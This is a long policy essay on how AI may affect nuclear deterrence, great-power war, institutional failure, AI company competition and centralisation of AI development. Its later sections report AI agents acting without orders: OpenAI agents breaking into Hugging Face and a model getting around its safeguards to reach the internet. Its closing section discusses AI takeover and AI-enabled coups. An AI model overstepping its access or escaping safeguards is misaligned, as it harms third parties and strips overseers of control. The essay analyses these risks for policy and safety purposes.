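According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this principle in November 2024. That year General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve decisions about nuclear forces but must never make them.

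These promises are useful because they rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they apply mainly to the fourth of the five steps, the choice. A president would still be keeping the promise if they approved a launch within minutes based on an AI system's warning, an AI summary and a list of options that AI helped to write. A stronger commitment would also cover warning systems, for instance by requiring that at least one source of warning work without AI. A rival would find this hard to verify, since outsiders cannot easily see how another state's analysts work.

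### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Little followed until Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a new dialogue, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. At a summit in Washington that September, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), whose title uses Trump's preferred term for AI, reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

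The US and Chinese governments have not said publicly which AI incidents would call for a warning. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thinks both leaders should quickly be told about an incident that affected nuclear command systems.

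In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China were setting up the channel and expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the round of talks planned for November had taken place.

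Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", a term nobody has defined. That would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), says that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military decisions.

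Ordinary military contacts may matter more in the next crisis. Chinese and American officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If an AI system mistook an exercise for an attack, a phone call could correct the error within minutes, but only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.

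## Nuclear deterrence and the incentive to strike first

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. As long as both rivals have it, neither can win a nuclear war by starting one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give up anything that Russia would risk nuclear war to keep. If AI eliminated one side's second-strike capability, the other side could threaten to destroy it with little fear of retaliation.

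In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways an attacker could prevent nuclear retaliation. The attacker could find and destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the systems that pass on the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

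### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. They can stay underwater for months and hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for them, which is getting harder as shipping noise increases and engineers build quieter submarines. In February 2009, a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

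AI could help find missile submarines by combining many weak signals, such as faint sounds, the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull and the slight wake that satellite radar can sometimes detect. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines. But covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most have limited range and endurance. Some sensors would have to sit in waters close to Russia or China, whose navies could sabotage them. A navy can also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

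A navy can still fall behind in hiding its submarines for a while. In parts of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, it could not have destroyed all Soviet nuclear forces.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which they move between sites and hide in tunnels and under bridges. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, because satellites collect more images than analysts can examine. A model could learn to recognise the trucks from existing pictures, including those of Chinese military parades, and greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bomb.

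The countermeasures are mostly simple. An army can hang netting over roads, build decoy trucks, move under cloud or drive faster. In a crisis it could also attack the satellites. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon suggests moving at random. If crews choose their next hiding place by rolling dice, even a very intelligent system cannot predict it and has to detect the move itself.

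### Blocking the order to retaliate

A country also needs working command systems to retaliate. The United States has more than 150 of these, including satellites that detect missile launches, radars, command posts and radio links. AI would do little to help an enemy destroy some of them. For example, an enemy may already know the location of a bunker 700 metres underground, but even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy it.

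Cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to disable these systems, given how quickly AI models have improved at hacking. An attack might only delay retaliation, but a delay could give the attacker time to hunt for launchers. Governments can make such attacks harder by disconnecting the most important systems from outside networks and running backups on different software. The attacker would also have to stay hidden inside the network, possibly for months, and could not rehearse on the real system. If the victim discovered the intrusion, it might think a nuclear attack was about to begin.

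Even destroying the government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that it could retaliate if its leaders were dead, and Russia reportedly still has it.

### Shooting down the survivors

A country under missile attack has at most about 30 minutes to detect the launch, track warheads moving at around 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys and hit them. AI could help predict the warheads' paths and identify the decoys. But it would have to learn from data about the decoys, and rivals have a strong incentive to hide or falsify that data.

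Missile defence is also expensive. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Rivals can add decoys for much less than interceptors cost, or use missiles that change course in flight. They can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory in advance.

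Missile defence is more dangerous when combined with a first strike, because it then has to stop only the missiles that survive the strike. A system that would fail against a thousand missiles might stop the five that were left.

### Sixty launchers

Suppose a country has 60 mobile launchers, and a first strike destroys each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 60 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, and on average three survive. If the probability for each launcher rises to 0.99, the chance of destroying them all is about 55%. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need the chance of missing any given launcher to be no more than about 1 in 6,000.

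Missile defence could improve the attacker's odds as much as better targeting would. If the strike destroys 95% of the launchers and interceptors stop 80% of the missiles launched from the rest, the chance that no missile gets through is also about 55%, assuming one warhead per launcher and no decoys.

The launchers' fates would probably not be independent, because the attacker would rely on the same satellites and software to find them all. Suppose this network works 95% of the time. When it works, the strike destroys each launcher with probability 0.99. When deception or a fault defeats it, the probability falls to 0.19. Each launcher's overall chance of being destroyed is still 0.95, but if the network failed, most of the launchers would probably survive.

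| | Independent outcomes | One shared sensor network |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the strike destroys all 60 launchers | 5% | 52% |
| Average number of surviving launchers | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that 10 or more survive | Less than 0.1% | 5% |

A shared network makes complete success much more likely, but it also creates a 5% chance that the strike fails badly, leaving about 49 launchers on average. The attacker could not test the network beforehand against a rival doing its best to fool it, and one good deception could save most of the defender's force.

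A single launcher that survived a first strike could destroy a city, and one submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Many academics think that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack, so destroying 90% of a rival's arsenal would bring little benefit. American governments have long held instead that losing two cities is much better than losing twenty, a view known as damage limitation.

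Damage limitation matters most when a leader thinks war is coming anyway. Suppose he cares only about minimizing his own country's deaths, and expects 100 million if his rival attacks first. If the rival could still kill 90 million after absorbing a first strike, striking first makes sense only when he thinks the rival is more than 90% likely to attack. If AI reduced the retaliation to 10 million deaths, that threshold would fall to 10%. His rival can make the same calculation and may decide to fire before losing its weapons.

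AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it doesn't make a perfect first strike possible. Fearon thinks a planned attack in peacetime is unlikely and considers this mutual fear in a crisis the greater danger.

### Will deterrence survive?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI, mainly because an attacker has to succeed at everything at once, without a rehearsal, while the defender only has to create doubt. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether he would risk the country on that claim.

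Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost has been the main obstacle to a successful first strike. An attacker would need dense networks of satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, which are physically possible but have been too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork and cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then build these systems faster than its rival could afford to respond. More accurate missiles would also allow smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might then be less reluctant to order one.

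The cost argument is the most original part of Pimpale's case, but his figures do not fully support it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, before counting decoys.

Pimpale also uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of their spending AI could affect. Research and overheads make up about half to two-thirds of their total spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, the companies would also have to make and launch their rockets for roughly 70% to 80% less. Some of that saving is possible, since engineers' work makes up much of the price of specialised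 parts, but Pimpale says his forecast does not depend on better robots.

The two sides also disagree about the cost of hiding nuclear weapons. Pimpale considers a threatened country that builds more silos, submarines and launchers, which could bankrupt it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the country to use netting, decoys and false signals as well, which are cheap and do not require advanced AI. Submarines may also be harder to find than Pimpale assumes. He says laser-equipped satellites could detect them up to 200 metres down, but the lasers that aircraft use to map the seabed today rarely reach deeper than about 70 metres, even in clear water.

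Their other major disagreement is about whether threatened states can adapt in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's optimism depends on these states adapting at least as fast as AI improves, and they say that very rapid progress could change their conclusion. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites going up and have years to react, but they might not notice if the United States suddenly became much better at analysing images it already had. Such a breakthrough could briefly give the United States an advantage its rivals did not know about.

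For large arsenals, Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the stronger case, because Pimpale's scenario requires a huge and long-lasting lead. Smaller nuclear powers are more vulnerable. All of Britain's nuclear weapons are assigned to four submarines, at least one of which is always at sea. An enemy that could reliably follow one submarine might threaten Britain's entire deterrent.

Protecting an arsenal can also be dangerous. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing contact with its forces may give junior officers the authority to launch. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) warns that more states might build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. These measures make a first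 strike less tempting, but they also make a false alarm more likely to start a war.

### Attacking before a rival becomes too strong

A state may also attack because it expects to be much weaker later. Fearon explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a deal both prefer to fighting. But a state that is becoming stronger cannot make a binding promise not to demand more once it has the power to get it.

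Suppose two states are arguing over something worth 100 points, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 points to it. If its chance of winning later falls to 20%, the rising state could expect 80 − 10 = 70 points from a war and would have no reason to accept less in a deal. The declining state could then get at most 30 points peacefully, which is less than the 50 it expects from fighting now. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 50%, it could hope for up to 60 points and would have less reason to fight. In general:

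Preventive war becomes tempting when: expected loss of power > combined costs of fighting

Here, the shift in power would lose one state 40 points, more than the 20 points both sides together would lose by fighting. Nuclear weapons usually prevent preventive war because they make it enormously destructive. If each side would lose 500 points in a war, no shift in power over a 100-point stake could justify fighting. Preventive war between nuclear powers therefore becomes more plausible if a state thinks it can avoid retaliation, or thinks losing the AI race would threaten its survival.

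Leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than its real capabilities. In the example, a leader who thinks there is a 25% chance that a rival's AI project will cause the 40-point loss expects to lose 10 points, which is not worth a war. If he thinks the chance is 75%, he expects to lose 30 points, and war looks worthwhile even if the project would have failed. Leaders who exaggerate their own AI projects could therefore frighten a rival into attacking.

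In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI, related work from RAND, an American research organisation, implies that teaching leaders how powerful AI could become may be necessary for good policy but could also make them more willing to attack a rival's project.

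The historical record on preventive attacks is mixed. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. It also did not use its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949 to destroy the Soviet Union. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, but the consequences of losing an AI race are far less clear. That uncertainty could make them cautious or lead them to imagine the worst.

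### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states would attack each other's AI projects before they would attack each other's armies. A state that first built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, might dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would have a reason to disable the project before it succeeded, and fear of that response might stop states from trying to build it. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction.

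They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies steal information about the project.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly damage its training data, its chips or the model itself.
3. Cyberattacks openly disrupt data centres or their power supplies.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy them.
5. The attacker threatens targets unrelated to AI, or the conflict widens into general hostilities.

They think this kind of deterrence already exists, because a large AI project is very hard to protect. A buried data centre could take three to five times as long to build, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get at it. Conventional weapons can also reach data centres. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, though it did so as part of its war with the United States and not to stop an AI project.

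One objection is that a state may not know when to act. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute compares detecting superintelligence with detecting the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, when American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters. Even with this evidence, some American officials refused to believe the test had happened. No similar instrument would reveal that an AI system had become superintelligent, and satellite pictures of a data centre do not show what its chips are doing.

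Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that a spy could learn a lot by hacking a company's phones or office messages, and that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. They also suggest that an AI inspector could check a project's code and report only whether it followed the rules, so that no secrets leaked. They admit this is speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspector, which would be hardest in the kind of race the paper describes.

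It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* tries to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary services, and identifies AI that carries out AI research entirely by itself as the greatest concern. But companies could automate research gradually, using the same chips that run their chatbots. A government might cross a rival's red line without knowing where the line was. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because a nuclear attack cannot be mistaken for commercial research.

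Sabotage could also escalate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend telling rivals in advance what each step means, relying on cyberattacks instead of bombs, and building data centres far from cities. These measures would save lives if an attack happened, but they do not address how easy sabotage is to disguise, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang attribute to AI training often going wrong for ordinary reasons. A victim that thinks the failure was a bug learns nothing and tries again, while one that suspects sabotage may retaliate, perhaps against the wrong country.

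The idea still has some merit, because a frightened state would be better off with an option that harms it much less than war would, especially if that option delays a dangerous project and kills nobody. But a state also needs less justification for an attack that it expects to be less harmful to itself. If it expected to lose 5 points from sabotage, instead of the 20 in the earlier example, a much smaller expected loss of power could provoke an attack, and the victim might not limit its response to sabotage.

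MAIM is therefore more convincing as a prediction of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping the peace. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also do not want a permanent standoff, and hope the threat of sabotage will push states towards inspections.

### Five ways AGI could upset the balance

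A first strike is only one way that AI could change the balance between states. RAND's Jim Mitre listed five problems in his testimony to the US Senate, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025): a sudden decisive weapon, a broader shift in power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability during the AI race.

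Fearon's example of a decisive weapon is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot launch one in return. He does not think this is likely enough to justify an arms race or an attack on a rival's project, because a state that had lost its computer networks could still have its nuclear weapons. Such a cyberattack could make a conventional attack more successful, though, at least until the victim repaired its systems.

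A shift in power could come from many smaller improvements in factories, logistics and weapons. Mitre thinks the countries that adopt AGI best may gain more than the one that invents it. Nuclear weapons would still protect a country's own territory, but they are much less useful for protecting distant allies and interests. Goldstein and Salib argue that a state with AGI could win wars that its nuclear-armed rivals did not think were worth a nuclear exchange. They doubt, for example, that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

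Fearon is more worried about non-experts. If AGI let anyone design a deadly and highly infectious disease, someone among eight billion people would probably release one, whatever the threat of retaliation. The United States and China both have an interest in preventing this, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. But AI that helps make diseases can also help make medicines, so it would be harder to control than uranium.

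AI systems acting without orders could start a conflict that no government wanted. If one attacked a country's power grid or early-warning satellites, that country's government might blame a rival. OpenAI's agents acted without orders when they broke into Hugging Face. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are setting up would help if the government whose AI was responsible knew about the attack and admitted it.

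NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), an account of a talk by Mitre, reports his warning that progress on one of these problems may make another worse. A government that races to build a decisive weapon first makes its rival more afraid. If it shares its AI widely to calm that fear, it may also help people who want to make biological weapons.

Some measures avoid this conflict. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), RAND researchers recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster during the transition to AGI, whoever develops it first, partly by making its systems more resilient. For nuclear forces, that could mean better decoys, more random movements and command links that do not depend on a single network. A rival has little reason to fear these measures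 because they do not help destroy its weapons. It has much more reason to fear a large missile defence, which could also shield a country from retaliation after it struck first.

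## How institutional failure raises other catastrophic risks

Failing institutions can start a catastrophe, as in a nuclear crisis. They can also be a risk factor, when they fail to stop a catastrophe that has another cause. The table covers four threats that failing institutions may be unable to stop. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them.

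| Threat | Institution needed | How AI could weaken it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of AI | Regulators who can inspect an AI project and stop it | Companies understand the models better than officials do, and competition makes both reluctant to stop | Good evidence that oversight is weak; no evidence on whether better oversight would prevent a catastrophe |
| Engineered pandemic | Disease surveillance, working hospitals and a health ministry that people trust | Excess reports, lost expertise, cyberattacks and distrust slow the response | Good evidence that cyberattacks disrupt hospitals; little that AI has made the response to an outbreak worse |
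| Great-power war | Communication between governments, reliable warnings and ways to verify agreements | AI advice hurries or misleads leaders, and rivals cannot easily check each other's software | Good evidence of escalation in simulations; none from a real crisis |
| Permanent tyranny | Courts, legislatures, and officials and soldiers who can refuse orders | AI replaces people who might refuse and makes surveillance cheaper | Moderate evidence on surveillance; only theory on permanence |

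To prevent a loss of control, a regulator would have to recognise a dangerous project and have the power to stop it. Recognising danger is hard even for the developer. When it revised its safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk of helping someone make a weapon, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A public agency with fewer experts would find it even harder to judge the risk.

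Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulators to be able to block the training, release or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. No US agency clearly has the authority to do this today. That power would help only while people could still stop the system.

Even a careful AI company has to rely on the state to detect and respond to pandemics. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI that could help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19. The company plans to block dangerous requests, identify the most likely routes to an attack, and recommend early detection and response measures to policymakers. Those recommendations would achieve little if the health ministry lacked the staff to carry them out.

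War and tyranny are linked, because a government that is not accountable to its own people is harder for other countries to check. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, but it provided for no inspections, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

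In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns that totalitarian regimes are bad at correcting their own mistakes and might accidentally let a rogue AI emerge. He also points out that countries have no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty, though he thinks controls built into AI chips could eventually provide one.

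### How much difference a risk factor makes

A simple calculation shows how weaker institutions could raise the total risk. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose a hazard has a 10% chance of arising. It becomes a catastrophe 5% of the time if institutions are working and 20% of the time if they are failing. With a 20% chance that institutions are failing:

Risk = 10% × (80% × 5% + 20% × 20%) = 0.8%

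If AI raises the chance of failing institutions to 40%, the risk becomes:

Risk = 10% × (60% × 5% + 40% × 20%) = 1.1%

The total risk rises by 0.3 percentage points, or more than a third. Different assumptions give very different results:

| Illustrative case | Risk if institutions have a 20% chance of failing | Risk if they have a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Failing institutions also double the chance of the hazard | 1.2% | 1.9% |
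| The hazard becomes a catastrophe 6% of the time under failing institutions, instead of 20% | 0.52% | 0.54% |
| The same institutions protect against four such hazards | 3.1% | 4.3% |

The third case applies to hazards that are nearly as dangerous for a well-run country as for a badly run one. The fourth case is the best argument for taking risk factors seriously, because one weakness can make several catastrophes more likely. But that argument assumes that the same failure affects all four defences, and a country with a bad electoral commission may still have an excellent disease agency.

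Nobody can yet estimate most of these inputs. There is a historical record of natural pandemics but not of engineered ones, and no catastrophic loss of control over AI has happened. Countries' results during COVID-19 give some idea of how much good institutions help, but a deadlier disease might overwhelm every country's institutions. The chance that institutions are failing also depends on what counts as failure. V-Dem's scores for courts and legislatures, for example, do not show whether an agency could halt an AI training run. The least certain input is how much AI changes that chance, which is the reason for doing the calculation.

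Governments could measure part of this by testing their own institutions. They could report a simulated outbreak through the normal channels, or ask a regulator to stop a mock AI project, and record how long each response takes.

### How competition weakens safety commitments

Competition can weaken several defences at once. A company that pauses to test its model may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that restrains its companies may fall behind a rival state.

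Anthropic's policy shows this pressure. In 2023 the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive cited competitors "blazing ahead" as part of the reason.

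The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It must also delay if all its closest competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched their safety. Neither commitment applies when the race is close and even one of those competitors cannot make that argument, which is when competition puts the most pressure on safety. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept its appendix on competitors.

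Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the change was smaller than it looked. Since its second version, the policy had contained a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic also kept the safeguards it already had. The old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered burdensome measures. Williams and Freund think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

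Competition can also improve safety. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and these frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in it. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade-off because Anthropic's example encourages others to race and, in his view, even its best safety practices are inadequate.

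The events of July to September 2026 also support both views. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training. Siegler (2026) observed in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that by 19 August the leading companies seemed to be slowing down, though they had made no formal agreement to do so. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI delayed training again that month after a model got around its safeguards and reached the internet.

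So companies can hold back despite competition, especially after a frightening incident. But these pauses were short, and the companies decided for themselves when to end them. The same is true of Anthropic's latest delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company has postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders cannot check either the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic released new products on 22 September and 9 November. It also quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos model from February to June. If so, Anthropic gave up a real advantage soon after dropping its pledge, though it was ahead at the time.

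A simple game shows what it would take to make restraint last. Suppose two companies each get 10 points if both delay and 4 if neither does, and a company that delays alone gets 0. If racing alone is worth 8 points, both companies do best if both delay. Each will delay if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, and outside evaluators could give them that confidence. If racing alone is worth 12 points, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so lasting restraint would also require a penalty for racing. A company's public support for slowing down does not show which game it is playing, because even a company that intends to race benefits if its rivals slow down.

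A joint slowdown by companies might also count as illegal collusion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, which says OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem and could also impose penalties.

But a national law would not bind other countries. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, while the US lead over China is far shorter. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If Lifland is right about how long safety work will take, slowing down without China cannot be enough. However,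 his plan depends on China responding to a pause by negotiating instead of catching up.

### A blackout on election day

Institutions can also fail together because each needs information from another. Suppose the power goes out in a country's largest city, which mostly supports the opposition, on the afternoon of a close presidential election. The electricity company uses AI to balance the grid, and its engineers cannot immediately tell whether the cause was a software error, an attack by a foreign government or domestic sabotage.

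The electoral commission has to decide whether to extend voting. A recording appears in which the president seems to order the blackout, and his office calls it a fake. Mobile phone masts run out of battery power, so many people in the city don't hear from those disputing the recording or get the commission's instructions. The president considers emergency powers, which the opposition calls a coup.

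Then security officials find foreign hackers in the electricity company's network. Hackers also break into networks that later fail for other reasons, so this discovery doesn't prove an attack. Suppose, again for illustration, that before the discovery the chance of an accident was 80%, of a foreign attack 15% and of domestic sabotage 5%. Suppose also that investigators would find signs of foreign hackers 30% of the time after an accident and 90% of the time after either kind of deliberate attack, since a domestic saboteur could use foreign hackers or imitate them. The discovery then raises the chance of a foreign attack to 32%, but an accident is still the most likely cause, at 57%.

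An AI summary that reads only "foreign intrusion confirmed" could lead the president to put the armed forces on alert. A rival country, which may have done nothing, sees the alert and responds with its own. Meanwhile, the courts cannot judge whether emergency powers are justified until they know the cause of the incident, and half the public no longer trusts the agencies investigating it.

Finding the cause of a real blackout can take weeks. On 28 April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Grid operators found no sign of a cyberattack, but the next day a Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage. Seven weeks later, the Spanish government published its findings, which blamed poor voltage control on the grid. The blackout did not fall on the day of a national election, and most people had power again by the following morning.

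Even the imagined blackout would probably end with a late election result and a long dispute. It would become a catastrophe only if the alerts led to a nuclear war, or if the president used the emergency to seize power permanently. Officials can reduce both dangers by planning responses that do not depend on knowing who caused the blackout. Electoral law could extend voting automatically after a long power cut, polling stations could use paper ballots, and the president could tell the rival government what the alert was for.

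### When one remedy undermines another

Bengio argues that governments must find solutions to each AI threat that do not make the others worse. This is hard to do. For example, centralising Western AGI development in a single project would end most of the competition between Western companies and might make dangerous models harder to steal, but it would also leave one group in control of the most powerful technology in the West.

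Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project could combine Western developers' computing power and gain a larger lead over China, which would give it time to slow down before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by centralising too, and governments would find it politically harder to stop a project they had justified as a way to beat China. The effect on security is also unclear, because one project would have more money for defence but would attract more serious attacks.

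The effect on political power is clearer. With no Western competitors, few outsiders would have the expertise to discover that someone had given the AI a secret loyalty, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, but the government could later drop that rule, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, though it is very unsure.

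The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* deliberately makes only the case against centralisation, but it grants that having more developers may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. Bengio favours government-supervised partnerships with companies, and a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries under international control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes an international monopoly that would also stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. These plans are meant to limit competition without giving one government all the power, but they need trust and verification between countries that are missing now.

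Secrecy creates a similar conflict. Giving fewer people access to a company's best model makes the model harder to steal, but it also leaves fewer employees who could report wrongdoing. The strongest security may require help from intelligence agencies, which would bring the project closer to the government that regulators and courts are supposed to restrain. The conflict is smaller if companies keep different things secret from different people. Auditors mostly need to know what the model can do, how the company trained it and who can give it orders. Evaluators who work inside the company can learn these things without taking a copy of the model, which is what thieves want.

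Regulators can also misuse their powers. An agency that can block a dangerous model could use the same power to punish a company for refusing an illegal request. In August, a US court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism. A president who fears a coup by an AI company might also put political allies in charge of supervising it, which could make his own coup easier. Giving the agency's leaders fixed terms and letting companies appeal quickly to a court would reduce these risks, though appeals would also delay action against dangerous models.

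### Would a human coup make an AI takeover more likely?

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power for themselves. Someone planning an AI-enabled coup would give AI systems much of the power they would need to take over. The planner also could not easily ask many people to check the systems, because most people would oppose the coup.

Seizing power with AI could arguably also reduce some of these risks. If the AI helps a leader seize power and then keeps obeying him, its obedience has held up under a difficult test. He may also end the competition between AI companies in his country, which would give him time to make later systems safer.

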